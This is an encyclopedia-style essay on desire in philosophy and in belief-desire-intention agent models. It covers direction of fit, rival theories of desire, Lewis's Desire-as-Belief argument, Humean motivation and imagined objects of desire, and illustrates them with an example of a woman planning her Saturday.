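# Desires in agent models: imagined states, feasibility and the step to intention

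## Beliefs, desires and intentions: the basic distinctions

Many models in philosophy and computer science describe an agent by three kinds of state: beliefs, desires and intentions. Roughly, beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like to be true, and intentions are what it has settled on doing. The agent is usually a person, but in the engineering literature it may be a program, such as one that schedules aircraft landings.

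People explain one another's actions every day by citing beliefs and desires. A man who is asked why he walked to the fridge might answer that he is thirsty (a desire) and that there is a drink in there (a belief). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, philosophers generally agree that such an answer gives his reason for going, but they dispute whether the reason is also the cause.

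Desire is the least constrained of the three notions. People want things they have never seen, things that are incompatible with one another, and things they know they will never have. They act on only some of what they want.

### Noor's Saturday

It is Friday, and Noor has six free hours on Saturday. She has five desires.

| What Noor desires | Value to her | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| To hear a lecture at 3 p.m. | 6 | Two hours |
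| To run with her club at 3 p.m. | 5 | One hour |
| To plant her garden in the morning | 7 | Four hours |
| For the day to be dry | – | None |
| To talk once more with her dead grandfather | – | – |

The last of these is impossible, and Noor knows it. The dry day needs no action from her, because she believes the day will be dry and could do nothing about the weather anyway. The lecture and the run start at the same hour, so she cannot have both. Yet Noor has made no error in having all five desires, and it is ordinary to want both the lecture and the run. She would have made an error in her thinking if she had promised herself to be at both at three o'clock.

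The values record how much Noor wants each of the first three things, on one scale. Philosophers call this the strength of a desire. On the usual account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets it out, one desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it, all else being equal, when she believes that she could satisfy either one but not both. The lecture and the run come close to being such a pair, except that the lecture takes an hour longer. One problem with this account is that a parent who is sleepy or low may be less disposed to act for a child's welfare than the same parent wide awake, yet it is hard to believe that the parent wants the child's welfare any less. Noor's values record only how much she wants each thing, so they stay the same if she wakes up tired.

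### What a state is about

Beliefs, desires and intentions are all about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a misleading name, because beliefs and fears have it just as much as intentions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern discussion to Franz Brentano, who proposed in 1874 that being directed at an object is the mark of everything mental. Brentano also saw that the object need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Likewise, Noor's fifth desire is still a desire even though the conversation it is about will not take place.

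The content of a mental state is what it is about. Most philosophers take the content of a desire to be a state of affairs, the kind of thing that a "that" clause describes. If Noor believes that Saturday will be dry and also desires that it be dry, her belief and desire have the same content, and only her attitude to it differs. Such states are usually called propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition.

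Ordinary speech does not always fit this pattern. People say that they want tea, not that they want it to be the case that they drink some tea. Some philosophers conclude that at least some desires are simply for objects, and add that animals have desires without any obvious grasp of propositions. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that even someone who just "wants tea" would be content with some outcomes and not with others. They would not be satisfied by owning a cup of tea and never drinking it, or perhaps by drinking one in ten years' time. Once there is a fact about which outcomes would satisfy the desire, its object can be called a state of affairs with little loss. This is very useful because states of affairs stand in logical relations, so that one can exclude another or be a means to it. Without such relations, it would be hard to say in what sense Noor's lecture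 and run conflict.

Even with that reply, it is still hard to state exactly what someone wants. A person who asks for tea and gets tea with arsenic in it can fairly say that they did not get what they wanted.

### Direction of fit

If belief and desire can share a content, the difference between them must lie in the attitude. The standard description of this difference comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) is the founding work of the modern philosophy of action. In her example, as retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if a list and the basket disagree, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

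Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction because it should match the world and is false if it does not. A desire has a world-to-mind direction because it is satisfied when the world comes to be as the agent desires. If it rains on Saturday, Noor's belief that the day would be dry was false, but her desire for a dry day is only unsatisfied, which is bad luck rather than an error. This contrast also begins to explain why she may want both the lecture and the run. She would have to be mistaken if she held two beliefs that could not both be true, but having two desires that cannot both be satisfied only means that she will be disappointed.

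Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires. Anscombe's shopping list illustrated the thought that guides action, which is closer to intention than to desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, someone intends to go shopping on Wednesday. Finding that she has not yet gone is no reason for her to drop the intention. She makes the world match it by going on Wednesday. Direction of fit therefore distinguishes beliefs from both desires and intentions, but something else must distinguish desires from intentions.

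Philosophers disagree about how much the metaphor of direction of fit can explain. In 1994, the philosopher Michael Smith tried to turn it into a literal claim about how beliefs and desires behave. On his account, when a person has a perception with the content that p is not the case, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to last and disposes the person to bring p about.

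Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argued that direction of fit cannot explain what belief and desire are. Their main objection concerns the perception that p is false. If that perception already includes believing that p is false, the account uses belief to explain belief. If it is a mere appearance, the account gives the wrong answers. For example, an experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot dry road but never stops believing that the road is dry. The account also fails for some desires. Sue, a fair-weather fan, wants her team to win, and the desire fades as soon as she sees them losing, yet it was a desire while she had it. Sobel and Copp add that it does not help to recast the claim as one about how beliefs and desires *ought* to respond to the world. One such version holds that a belief should be true while a desire need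 only be capable of satisfaction, but this assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction that the metaphor was supposed to explain.

This is a good objection to defining belief and desire by their direction of fit. It is much less of a problem for a more modest use of the phrase, which assumes we can already tell beliefs from desires and describes how each can fail. Some doubt even this use. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) lists the world-to-mind direction among the doctrines that the field has accepted with too little scrutiny.

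### Belief, desire, wish, goal and intention

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do, to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. A belief in this sense need not involve doubt or reflection. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include believing that one has a head and that there is a coffee mug on the desk.

A desire is a mental state that favours some state of affairs without settling whether to pursue it. Someone who desires tea will typically be inclined to make some, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, is essential to desire, but the definition does not depend on the answer.

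A wish is a desire for something that the agent believes she cannot bring about. Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather is a wish. Her desire for a dry day is strictly a wish too, even though she expects to get it, because she cannot control the weather. A wish can therefore be for something possible. The awkward cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include a desire never to have been born and a desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does, which may well be satisfied. Philosophers who hold that desires just are dispositions to act sometimes deny that such states are true desires, and treat wishes as a separate but related attitude. It is simpler to count wishes as a special kind of desire.

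A goal is a desire that the agent has selected for pursuit, and it must meet requirements that other desires need not. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff require that goals be consistent with one another and that the agent believe she can achieve them. Something is feasible for an agent if she can achieve it, given her beliefs about the world and her own abilities. On Friday, Noor has five desires but no goals yet for Saturday.

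An intention is a state in which the agent has settled on doing something, usually as a means to a goal. If Noor makes planting the garden her goal, she may form the intention to buy seedlings on the way home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers speak of intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally, and they disagree about how the three are related. Intention for the future matters most for planning, and it can exist before the agent takes any step towards the act. For example, a reviewer can intend to write a book review before opening the book. Many philosophers, following Michael Bratman, hold that such an intention is more than the agent's strongest desire. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends the opposing view that an intention is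 just a desire paired with a belief.

Practical reasoning is about what to do, while theoretical reasoning is about what to believe. For Noor, whether Saturday will be dry is a theoretical question, and how to spend the afternoon is a practical one. Practical reasoning has two parts, choosing ends and finding means to them. In their lecture notes for computer science students, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) call the first part deliberation and the second means-ends reasoning. They call the output of deliberation an intention, but under the definitions above it is a goal. Philosophers disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in a judgement about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself.

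Desires can also be standing or occurrent. While Noor is asleep on Friday night, she still wants to plant her garden, but the desire is playing no part in her mind, so it is a standing desire. It becomes an occurrent desire when it becomes active, say because she passes a garden centre and starts thinking about seedlings. A person may not act on an occurrent desire. Someone who gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to stay in bed, but is acting against it. On the usual definition, a person can also have an occurrent desire without being aware of it. A man's desire for a new inkstand might make him clumsy enough to break the old one, even if the desire never crosses his mind.

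Standing desires seem to explain some of what people do and notice. If one visitor notices a new tin of tea on a kitchen counter and another doesn't, the natural explanation is that the first already wanted to try new teas, even while she was thinking of something else. Some philosophers accept only occurrent desires as real and regard a standing desire as a mere tendency to produce them. They can answer that whatever underlies the tendency explains the difference between the visitors, but it is closer to ordinary thought to call that underlying thing a desire. Counting standing desires as desires is also more convenient for a model of planning, since most of what a person wants on a given day is not in her thoughts at any one moment.

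### The BDI model and its vocabulary

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model goes back to Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Earlier accounts had explained action by belief and desire alone. Bratman argued that people also need intentions as a separate state, because they have limited time to think. Computer scientists took up the idea at once, since their programs had limited time too. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) sketched an agent with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, in which the plans already adopted reduce the options the agent must consider. According to John Pollock's *Planning Agents*, the first such design to become a working program was the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987. The first logicians to follow were Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque and, at about the same time, Rao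 and Georgeff. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, lists a system for diagnosing faults on the space shuttle among the model's applications. In the same paper, Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the 1988 agent, cautions that a model can use all three notions and still reject Bratman's claim about what intentions do.

The meanings of these words shifted along the way, especially those of "goal" and "desire". Georgeff writes that desires are "more commonly though somewhat loosely" called goals, and notes that in a program a goal may simply be the value of a variable. Cohen and Levesque's logic has no operator for desire in the ordinary sense. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) explain in *BDI Logics* that a "goal" in that logic is a preference already filtered by the agent's beliefs about what is realisable. Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather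 could not appear there as a goal, because she is certain that it will never happen.

Even a single paper can give conflicting accounts of whether an agent's desires must be consistent. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system with orders to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get as many as possible through the runway. The system may be unable to do all three. They call these objectives desires and remark in a footnote that desires, unlike goals, may be incompatible with one another. A few pages later, in their logic, they adopt an axiom that requires an agent's desires to be consistent.

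## What makes a state a desire, and what desires do in practical reasoning

Desire typically affects what a person does, feels and attends to, and philosophers have based a separate theory of desire on nearly every one of these effects. The table, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives each theory's central condition.

| Theory | An agent desires that p if ... | Associated with |
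|---|---|---|
| Action-based | she is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring about p | Michael Smith, Robert Stalnaker |
| Pleasure-based | she is disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, and displeasure in its seeming that not-p | Galen Strawson, Carolyn Morillo |
| Attention-based | the thought of p keeps coming to her in a favourable light, and draws her attention to apparent reasons for p | T. M. Scanlon |
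| Learning-based | she uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning | Fred Dretske, Timothy Schroeder |
| Good-based | she believes that p is good, or p appears good to her | Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie (for appearance) |

One way to compare the theories is to ask whether each can count Noor as desiring to talk with her dead grandfather. A desire that pi be rational, a ratio of two whole numbers, is a harder case because pi could never have been rational, whereas Noor could once have talked with her grandfather.

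### Dispositions to act

The action-based theory has the most supporters. In its simplest form, it says that to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that bring about p. This definition is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Smith's version, shown in the table, avoids the problem by including the agent's beliefs about what her actions will achieve.

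According to Stalnaker's 1984 definition, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about p if one's beliefs were true. Suppose Noor drives to a garden centre for seedlings, not knowing that it closed last week. Her trip still shows that she wants seedlings, because she would have got some if her beliefs had been true. Stalnaker likewise defines belief in terms of desire, as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. An observer therefore has to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together.

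Even these versions may count too many states as desires. Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, and his nerves dispose him to serve in just that way, but he has no desire to double-fault. Some philosophers respond that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, as a heart's function is to pump blood. The player's belief does not have the function of making him double-fault, so it is not a desire.

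Noor's desire to talk with her dead grandfather raises the opposite worry, that the theory leaves out real desires. She believes that nothing she could do would let her talk with him, so she has no action to be disposed to take. Stalnaker's wording gives the same result, since no act of hers would reach him in a world where her beliefs were true. Reading Smith's condition as holding automatically when there are no suitable actions would count this as a desire, but it would also imply that Noor desires to talk with every other dead person and that nearly everyone desires that pi be rational.

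If the action theorist replies that these states are wishes and not true desires, then a change of belief alone can turn a wish into a desire. If Noor discovered that her grandfather was alive after all, she would go to see him at once, and it would be strange to say that she had only just started wanting to. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, is more modest. He sets aside what Tony Milligan calls "helpless desires", such as wanting to fly like a bird or to alter the past, because his subject is the desires that can lead to action. This is a sensible limit for a study of action, but it leaves open what Noor's state is.

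Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Wall, is that the disposition exists but is unlikely to lead a reasonable person to act. A glass packed in foam is fragile even if it never breaks. Likewise, Noor would dial a number if she came to believe that her grandfather would answer. This seems right about Noor but is less convincing about pi, because it is hard to say what someone would do if she believed she could change the value of pi. Even if there were an answer, it seems odd to say that her desire *consists* in what she would do if she were that confused.

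### Pleasure, attention and learning

The pleasure-based theory handles both cases. Noor would be delighted if it seemed to her, perhaps in a dream, that she was talking with her grandfather, and she is sad that she can't. Someone who wanted pi to be rational would enjoy reading a convincing but faulty proof that it was. The theory's condition concerns only how things seem, so it doesn't matter whether p could come about.

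Strawson favoured this theory for two reasons. He held that only conscious beings can have states that are about something, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to desire. He also thought it conceivable for a creature to feel pleasure and displeasure but have no dispositions to act, and that such a creature would still want whatever would please it. Some people with neurological injuries may be roughly like this.

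The main objection is that pleasure looks more like an effect of desire than like desire itself. Noor is pleased when her team wins because she wanted it to win. If her desire causes the pleasure, the two must be different things. A defender can say that the desire is the underlying disposition that produces the pleasure, but then it is less clear why the disposition should be defined by pleasure rather than by action.

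Morillo starts from the conceptual point that desires must be distinct from actions because they explain them. She then turns to neuroscience and, like Schroeder, thinks that a single structure, the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, produces the familiar effects of desire. Morillo identifies this system's activity with pleasure, and so takes desires to be episodes of pleasure. Schroeder thinks the activity *causes* pleasure, and that the system's output is a kind of unconscious learning in which rewards shape later behaviour. He identifies desires with the mechanisms of that learning. His view develops Dretske's idea that desires determine which states of affairs will drive the learning.

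The evidence favours Schroeder on the narrower question of pleasure. Activity in the reward system coincides with pleasure, and stimulating the system produces pleasure, but we would expect both findings on either view. However, rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without going through the system. These findings are hard to reconcile with Morillo's identification of pleasure with activity in that system. They do not establish the much larger claim that desire is a form of learning.

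On Schroeder's theory, Noor desires to talk with her grandfather if her brain treats the representation of their talking as a reward. The same could hold for a desire about pi. The theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days even if it didn't enjoy them, didn't mind clouds and couldn't move. Most people would find this very hard to believe. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, whose underlying nature we discover by investigation, and that a desire might therefore lack the features by which we usually recognise one.

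Scanlon's condition also fits Noor, whose thoughts keep returning to the questions she would ask her grandfather. It would fit the desire about pi if anyone were preoccupied enough with it. Scanlon offered the condition only as sufficient for desire, and it suits occurrent desires best. To cover Noor while she is asleep, it would have to include being disposed to have such thoughts. The condition is also limited to attention to reasons. A football fan notices reasons for her team to win, but she also notices news of the match and people discussing it, and these seem to be equally good signs of what she wants.

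According to holistic theories, an agent desires p if she has enough of the typical features of desire, and no single effect defines it. Their proponents usually leave "enough" vague. Noor's desire has no obvious link to action, but it would count because it has the pleasure, the attention and the favourable judgement. Holistic and learning-based theories can also explain why a sleepy parent wants a child's welfare as much as ever. Neither type of theory equates the strength of a desire with the strength of any one effect, so one effect can weaken while the desire stays the same.

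### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several of these theories to language agents. A language agent combines a large language model with software that stores memories and makes plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character in the town had a text file of its observations and goals, and the software used the model to turn relevant parts of the file into a plan for the day. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That character invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

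On a theory like Stalnaker's, this seems to be enough for desire. The character's behaviour would tend to produce a successful party if the observations in its file were true, and the definition requires neither consciousness nor a brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have desires on all viable theories of this kind. They accept that many of these theories also imply that much simpler programs have desires, which some readers will take as evidence that the theories are too permissive. On a pleasure-based theory that requires conscious feeling, language agents that lack consciousness would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of desire do not require consciousness, and that a person could conceivably desire to do her duty without getting any pleasure from it.

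Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider an objection from fiction. A novelist might give her characters detailed beliefs and desires and work out what each would do. The characters would then behave as if they wanted things, but they want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a thing has no desires of its own if the explanation of its behaviour always depends on someone else's thoughts about that behaviour, as with a puppet. But this reply may count against their own example. The language model produces a character's plans by working out what someone of that description would do, which is close to what the novelist does. If the model has thoughts about the character, the character looks like a puppet. They must therefore also assume that the model has no such thoughts.

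### Desire and goodness

The simplest good-based theory, which may have been Socrates' view, is that to want something is to believe it good. It appeals partly because believing it would be good to go to a school meeting often seems enough to get a person there. Archer mentions that the theory also helps explain why people accept "I want a glass of water" as an answer when they ask why someone is going to the kitchen. If a desire represents its object as good, it is easy to see how mentioning the desire could give a reason for going.

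The theory allows for impossible desires, because Noor can believe that it would be good to talk with her grandfather, and someone could believe that it would be good if pi were rational. But people also believe that some things would be good without wanting them. Stampe and Oddie therefore replaced belief with appearance, holding that to desire something is for it to *seem* good, much as one line can seem longer than another to a person who has measured both and knows they are equal. Stampe argued that a person can consistently say that something is good but does not seem good to her, but cannot consistently say that she wants it and that it does not seem good to her.

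Animals are a problem for both versions. A rat wants to get away from a cat, but it probably has no concept of goodness, or even a perception of it. If rats can want things without representing them as good, it is unclear why people could not. Defenders could say that a very primitive state counts as an appearance of goodness, but would then need to explain how that state differs from simply being drawn to something.

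### Lewis's argument against Desire as Belief

The philosopher David Lewis attacked the belief version with a proof. It appeared in two papers, *Desire as belief* and *Desire as belief II*, from 1988 and 1996, which Lewis reprinted in 1999. He used decision theory, which represents how strongly an agent believes something as a probability P, and how much she desires it as a value V. If V also runs from 0 to 1, the thesis he called Desire as Belief is that, for any proposition A, a rational agent has

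V(A) = P(A is good).

The simpler of his two arguments goes as follows.

1. Desire as Belief holds before and after the agent learns anything.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how much she desires A. This premise is called Invariance.
3. Suppose she learns that A is true. Her new degree of belief that A is good should be her old degree of belief that A is good *given* A, written P(A is good | A). By step 1, this is also her new desire for A.
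4. By step 2, her new desire equals her old one, which was P(A is good). So P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).
5. In other words, her beliefs about whether A is true and whether A is good must be independent, whatever she has learned so far. But evidence can easily make them dependent.

For example, let A be the proposition that the club's run goes through the woods. Noor has no idea whether it does, or whether that would be good, so she gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Then a friend who knows both answers tells her only that the run goes through the woods, or that it would be good if it did, or both.

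| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woods route, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Woods route, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Another route, but the woods would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Another route, and the woods would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Noor's belief that the woods route would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so by Desire as Belief she now desires it to degree 2/3. She then learns that the run does go through the woods. This leaves only the first two rows, and her belief that the route is good falls to 1/2. By Desire as Belief, her desire must also fall to 1/2, but by Invariance it must stay at 2/3. As Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*, claiming only that desire and belief are *nearly* equal does not help, because other examples produce much larger gaps.

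The weak point is Invariance, which *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) shows to be in conflict with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the one Lewis himself was using. On the usual interpretation of that theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day will not be thrilled to hear that she will. Suppose that a dry Saturday is worth 8 units more to Noor than a wet one, and that no news has a value of 0. If she thinks the two equally likely, the news of a dry day is worth 4 and the news of a wet day −4. If she is 80% sure that it will be dry, the values are 1.6 and −6.4. Once she is certain, news of a dry day is worth nothing, although she still prefers dry to wet by 8 units, as she did throughout.

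This is a good objection to Lewis's proof, but news value is not quite what people ordinarily mean by desire. Noor can be sure that Saturday will be dry and still want it to be. Lewis also defended Invariance separately. He argued that a complete specification of a possibility includes what is good in it, so an agent's opinions about what is good can't change its value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires possibilities that include claims about their own goodness, which someone who accepts Desire as Belief doesn't have to accept.

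Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, had already shown how to keep a restricted version of the thesis. They separate factual questions, such as where the run goes, from evaluative ones, such as whether a woodland run is good, and let the agent treat the two as independent. Learning a purely factual proposition then never changes her evaluative beliefs, so Desire as Belief and Invariance can both hold. The friend's hint causes trouble because it mixes the two kinds of question. Bradley and List argue that, after such a hint, it is unsurprising if learning the route changes Noor's view of its value, so there is no longer reason to insist on Invariance.

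Hájek and Pettit defend the thesis by letting the meaning of "A is good" depend on the agent's state of mind. The proposition her desire must match can then change with her beliefs, and the proof no longer works. Lewis had anticipated this defence and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make the matching proposition a claim about *objective* goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that his opponent never had to believe in objective goodness. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest instead adopting a causal version of decision theory, or limiting the result to extremely idealised agents. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's own principles imply that one of his assumptions is false.

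Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless think the simple equation is wrong because it can't represent one good thing as better than another, an objection that doesn't depend on Invariance. Suppose that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and are likely to drown. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Your desire to save both is about twice as strong as your desire to save either one. If your desire to save Ann matches a belief of 0.98, your desire to save both would have to match a belief of about 1.96, but a degree of belief can't exceed 1.

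Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed the natural repair, which is to match desire to how good the agent *expects* something to be, and argued that this is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson defend Broome's thesis by assuming that the content of claims about value is not fixed. Stampe and Oddie need not take a side in this dispute, because they take desire to be an appearance of goodness, which is not a belief and need not change with the evidence as a belief should.

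### Whether action needs a desire

Lewis wanted to defend a view of motivation that goes back to David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Lewis took "passions" to include calm desires, and "reason" to be the faculty that regulates belief. On his reading, people act to serve their desires according to their beliefs. In Michael Smith's version, a motivating reason to act consists of a desire and a belief that the act would satisfy that desire. Noor's reason for going to the garden centre would be her desire to plant the garden and her belief that the centre sells seedlings.

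Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a stronger version with two parts. The first is that action requires a desire and no other mental state except a belief about means. He leaves open whether that belief is always necessary, since a man who simply wants to move his hand may not need to believe that by moving his hand he will move his hand. The second part is that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire.

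The second part fits much of everyday planning. If Noor wants to plant her garden for its own sake and realises that she needs seedlings, she will come to want seedlings as a means, which philosophers call an instrumental desire. If she wants to be a good neighbour and decides that lending out her spade is one way to do that, her desire to lend it is a realizer desire, because lending it would be an instance of being a good neighbour rather than a means to it. In a rational person, the new desire is stronger the more she wants the original thing and the more she thinks the new thing would contribute to it.

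Smith thinks reasoning can do more than this. Suppose a person believes she would want to give money to the poor if she were fully rational. Smith argues that this belief itself tends to produce a desire to give. He uses this idea to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: that moral judgements are beliefs, that they motivate people, and that motivation requires a separate desire. Sinhababu objects that if beliefs can produce new desires without relying on existing ones, reason is no longer the slave of the passions in any interesting sense. Smith can reply that every action still involves a desire. They disagree about where motivation starts, and one could accept the first part of Sinhababu's theory while siding with Smith on the second.

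Other critics reject the first part as well. Philosophers such as Scanlon and John McDowell hold that judging that you ought to do something, or have reason to, can move you without any prior desire. Lewis describes a case that his opponents might use. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, a sensible and friendly candidate whom you like, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be best, and you seem to be acting against everything you want. Lewis replies that you also have a desire to hire the best philosopher. He calls this desire cold, unlike your warm desire to have Neiss as a colleague, but holds that cold desires can move people too.

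This reply depends on the evidence for the cold desire. If the vote is the only sign that you had it, the Humean seems to be applying the word "desire" to whatever moved you. Thomas Nagel made a similar point in 1970. He accepted that anyone who acts for a purpose can be said to want to achieve it, but argued that this desire may follow from their being moved by a reason, without explaining why they acted.

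Sinhababu tries to answer this worry by giving desire effects other than action. On his account, a desire always causes pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely, and displeasure when it comes to seem less likely. It also usually draws attention to things connected with its object. So if you really wanted the best philosopher, you should feel some relief when the vote goes Meane's way, even while dreading the department meetings. This makes the Humean claim much more informative, but also more open to counterexamples. An agent who did her duty and felt nothing about the result would be a counterexample to Sinhababu's account, though not to a purely action-based theory of desire.

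### Desire in the background

Another objection to the Humean view is that people seldom think about their desires when deciding what to do. When Noor considers planting the garden, she thinks about the soil, the season and the seedlings. She doesn't usually think, "I want to plant the garden, and this would satisfy that desire." If desires motivated every action, one might expect them to appear in her reasoning.

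Philip Pettit and Michael Smith explained in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990) why this does not follow. A desire is in the *background* of a decision if it helps explain the decision. It is in the *foreground* if the agent also treats the fact that she has it as a reason. Noor's desire can lead her to notice that the soil is ready and to act on that fact, while she thinks only about the garden. Foreground cases are less common. In one of Archer's examples, a man has a compulsive desire to wash his hands for the sixth time. He sees nothing good in washing them again, but he reasons from the facts that he has the desire and that washing would rid him of it.

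The distinction also narrows a disagreement with Jonathan Dancy, who, as Darwall (2003) reports in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, denies that the state of desiring something, or the fact that one desires it, is ever a motivating reason. Smith uses "motivating reason" for the psychological states that explain an action. If the phrase instead means a consideration that the agent acts on, then Noor's motivating reason is that the soil is ready, and a Humean can agree that her desire is not one. The hand-washer is a harder case for Dancy, because the fact that he has the desire seems to be the consideration he acts on. These points show that the Humean view is compatible with the observation that people rarely think about what they want, but they don't prove that there is a desire behind every action.

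Archer argues that nobody has yet shown that a background desire gives the agent any reason to act. A perception of rain gives Noor a reason to believe that it is raining because it makes her aware of a fact outside her mind. If desires made her aware of the goodness of what she wants, as the good-based theories suggest, they could give her reasons in the same way. Archer doubts that they do, and concludes that a desire is a way of selecting one course of action over another, with no more rational authority than a coin toss. On this view, Noor's stronger desire for the lecture could explain why she skipped the run without justifying her choice.

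## How a desire represents a state that is not perceived

On Friday, Noor can see her bare garden, but she cannot see the planted garden she wants. Most desires are likewise about something that has not happened yet or never will, so it is natural to say that their objects are imagined.

A desire can have imagined content in two senses. In the weaker sense, the person represents a state of affairs without perceiving it. In the stronger sense, she also has an experience of that state, such as a mental picture of seedlings in rows, and the desire is itself a kind of experience.

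Even the weaker claim has apparent exceptions. A hiker resting at the top of a hill may want to be where she is, and she already perceives what she wants. She may not be thinking about the next few minutes, so we can't assume that what she wants is to *stay* there. The claim is safer if limited to most desires, including those that call for planning.

### Imagined goods

Aristotle writes in *On the Soul* that an animal "is not capable of appetite without possessing imagination", where "appetite" covers desire of every kind. He argues that the object of appetite sets an animal in motion by being thought or imagined, while the object itself stays unmoved. A thirsty horse can therefore set off for a stream it cannot see. The object may be a real good or only an apparent one, and it produces movement only if action could bring it about.

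Aristotle's word was *phantasia*, which translators usually render as "imagination". He described it as "that in virtue of which an image occurs in us", but he seems to have applied the term broadly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Subordinate Psychic Faculties of Imagination and Desire* points out. *The Meaning of Phantasia in Aristotle's De Anima, III, 3-8* connects the word with appearing, and warns that "imagination" has associations with imitation that can obscure the Greek meaning. Aristotle thought that animals with no sense except touch have imagination and desire, though only "indefinitely". He probably did not mean that they picture their next meal. His view seems to be that an animal can want only what appears to it in some way, which is much closer to the weaker claim. He also did not think the object had to be absent, since he wrote that a pleasant thing close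 at hand can appear simply good to someone who fails to look ahead.

Thomas Aquinas held that a person who acts intentionally acts in the light of some imagined good. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, takes this doctrine from the philosopher Donald Davidson and adds that "imagined" must not suggest error. Noor may be right that a planted garden would be good. "Imagined" here seems to mean something like "supposed", in that the agent supposes the thing is good. Noor could suppose this about a cake she is looking at, so the doctrine does not require the object to be unperceived.

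Platts uses Anscombe's idea of a *desirability characterisation* to explain how we reveal the imagined good. We make sense of a desire by finding a description that shows what the agent finds good about the thing. If a man claims to want a saucer of mud but can't say what would be good about having one, we don't understand his desire and may doubt that he has it.

Platts thinks that people can have a desire before they can describe what is good about its object. A visitor to a foreign community might start wanting to join in its rituals, such as polishing the car on a Sunday morning, before they can say why the rituals are worth doing. Many of us are in this position with our own desires. For example, a lonely husband away from home kisses a photograph of his wife before sleeping, and it is hard to say what good he sees in this without crediting him with some very odd beliefs.

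In 1998, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gave the idea a more practical form for the design of artificial agents, defining goals as "internal anticipatory and regulatory representations of action results" (quoted in Ferrario and Oltramari, *Towards a Computational Ontology of Mind*). An agent with such a goal represents a result before achieving it and adjusts its actions according to the effects it perceives. For example, Noor digs until the hole is as deep as the one she has in mind. The definition suits goals better than desires in general, because Noor can also desire to talk with her dead grandfather, which no action of hers could bring about. Castelfranchi later worked with Fabio Paglieri on how goals in this sense become intentions.

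### Desires computed from beliefs

Ferrario and Oltramari published their ontology in 2004. In computer science, an ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Programs by different designers can exchange information more easily if they share one.

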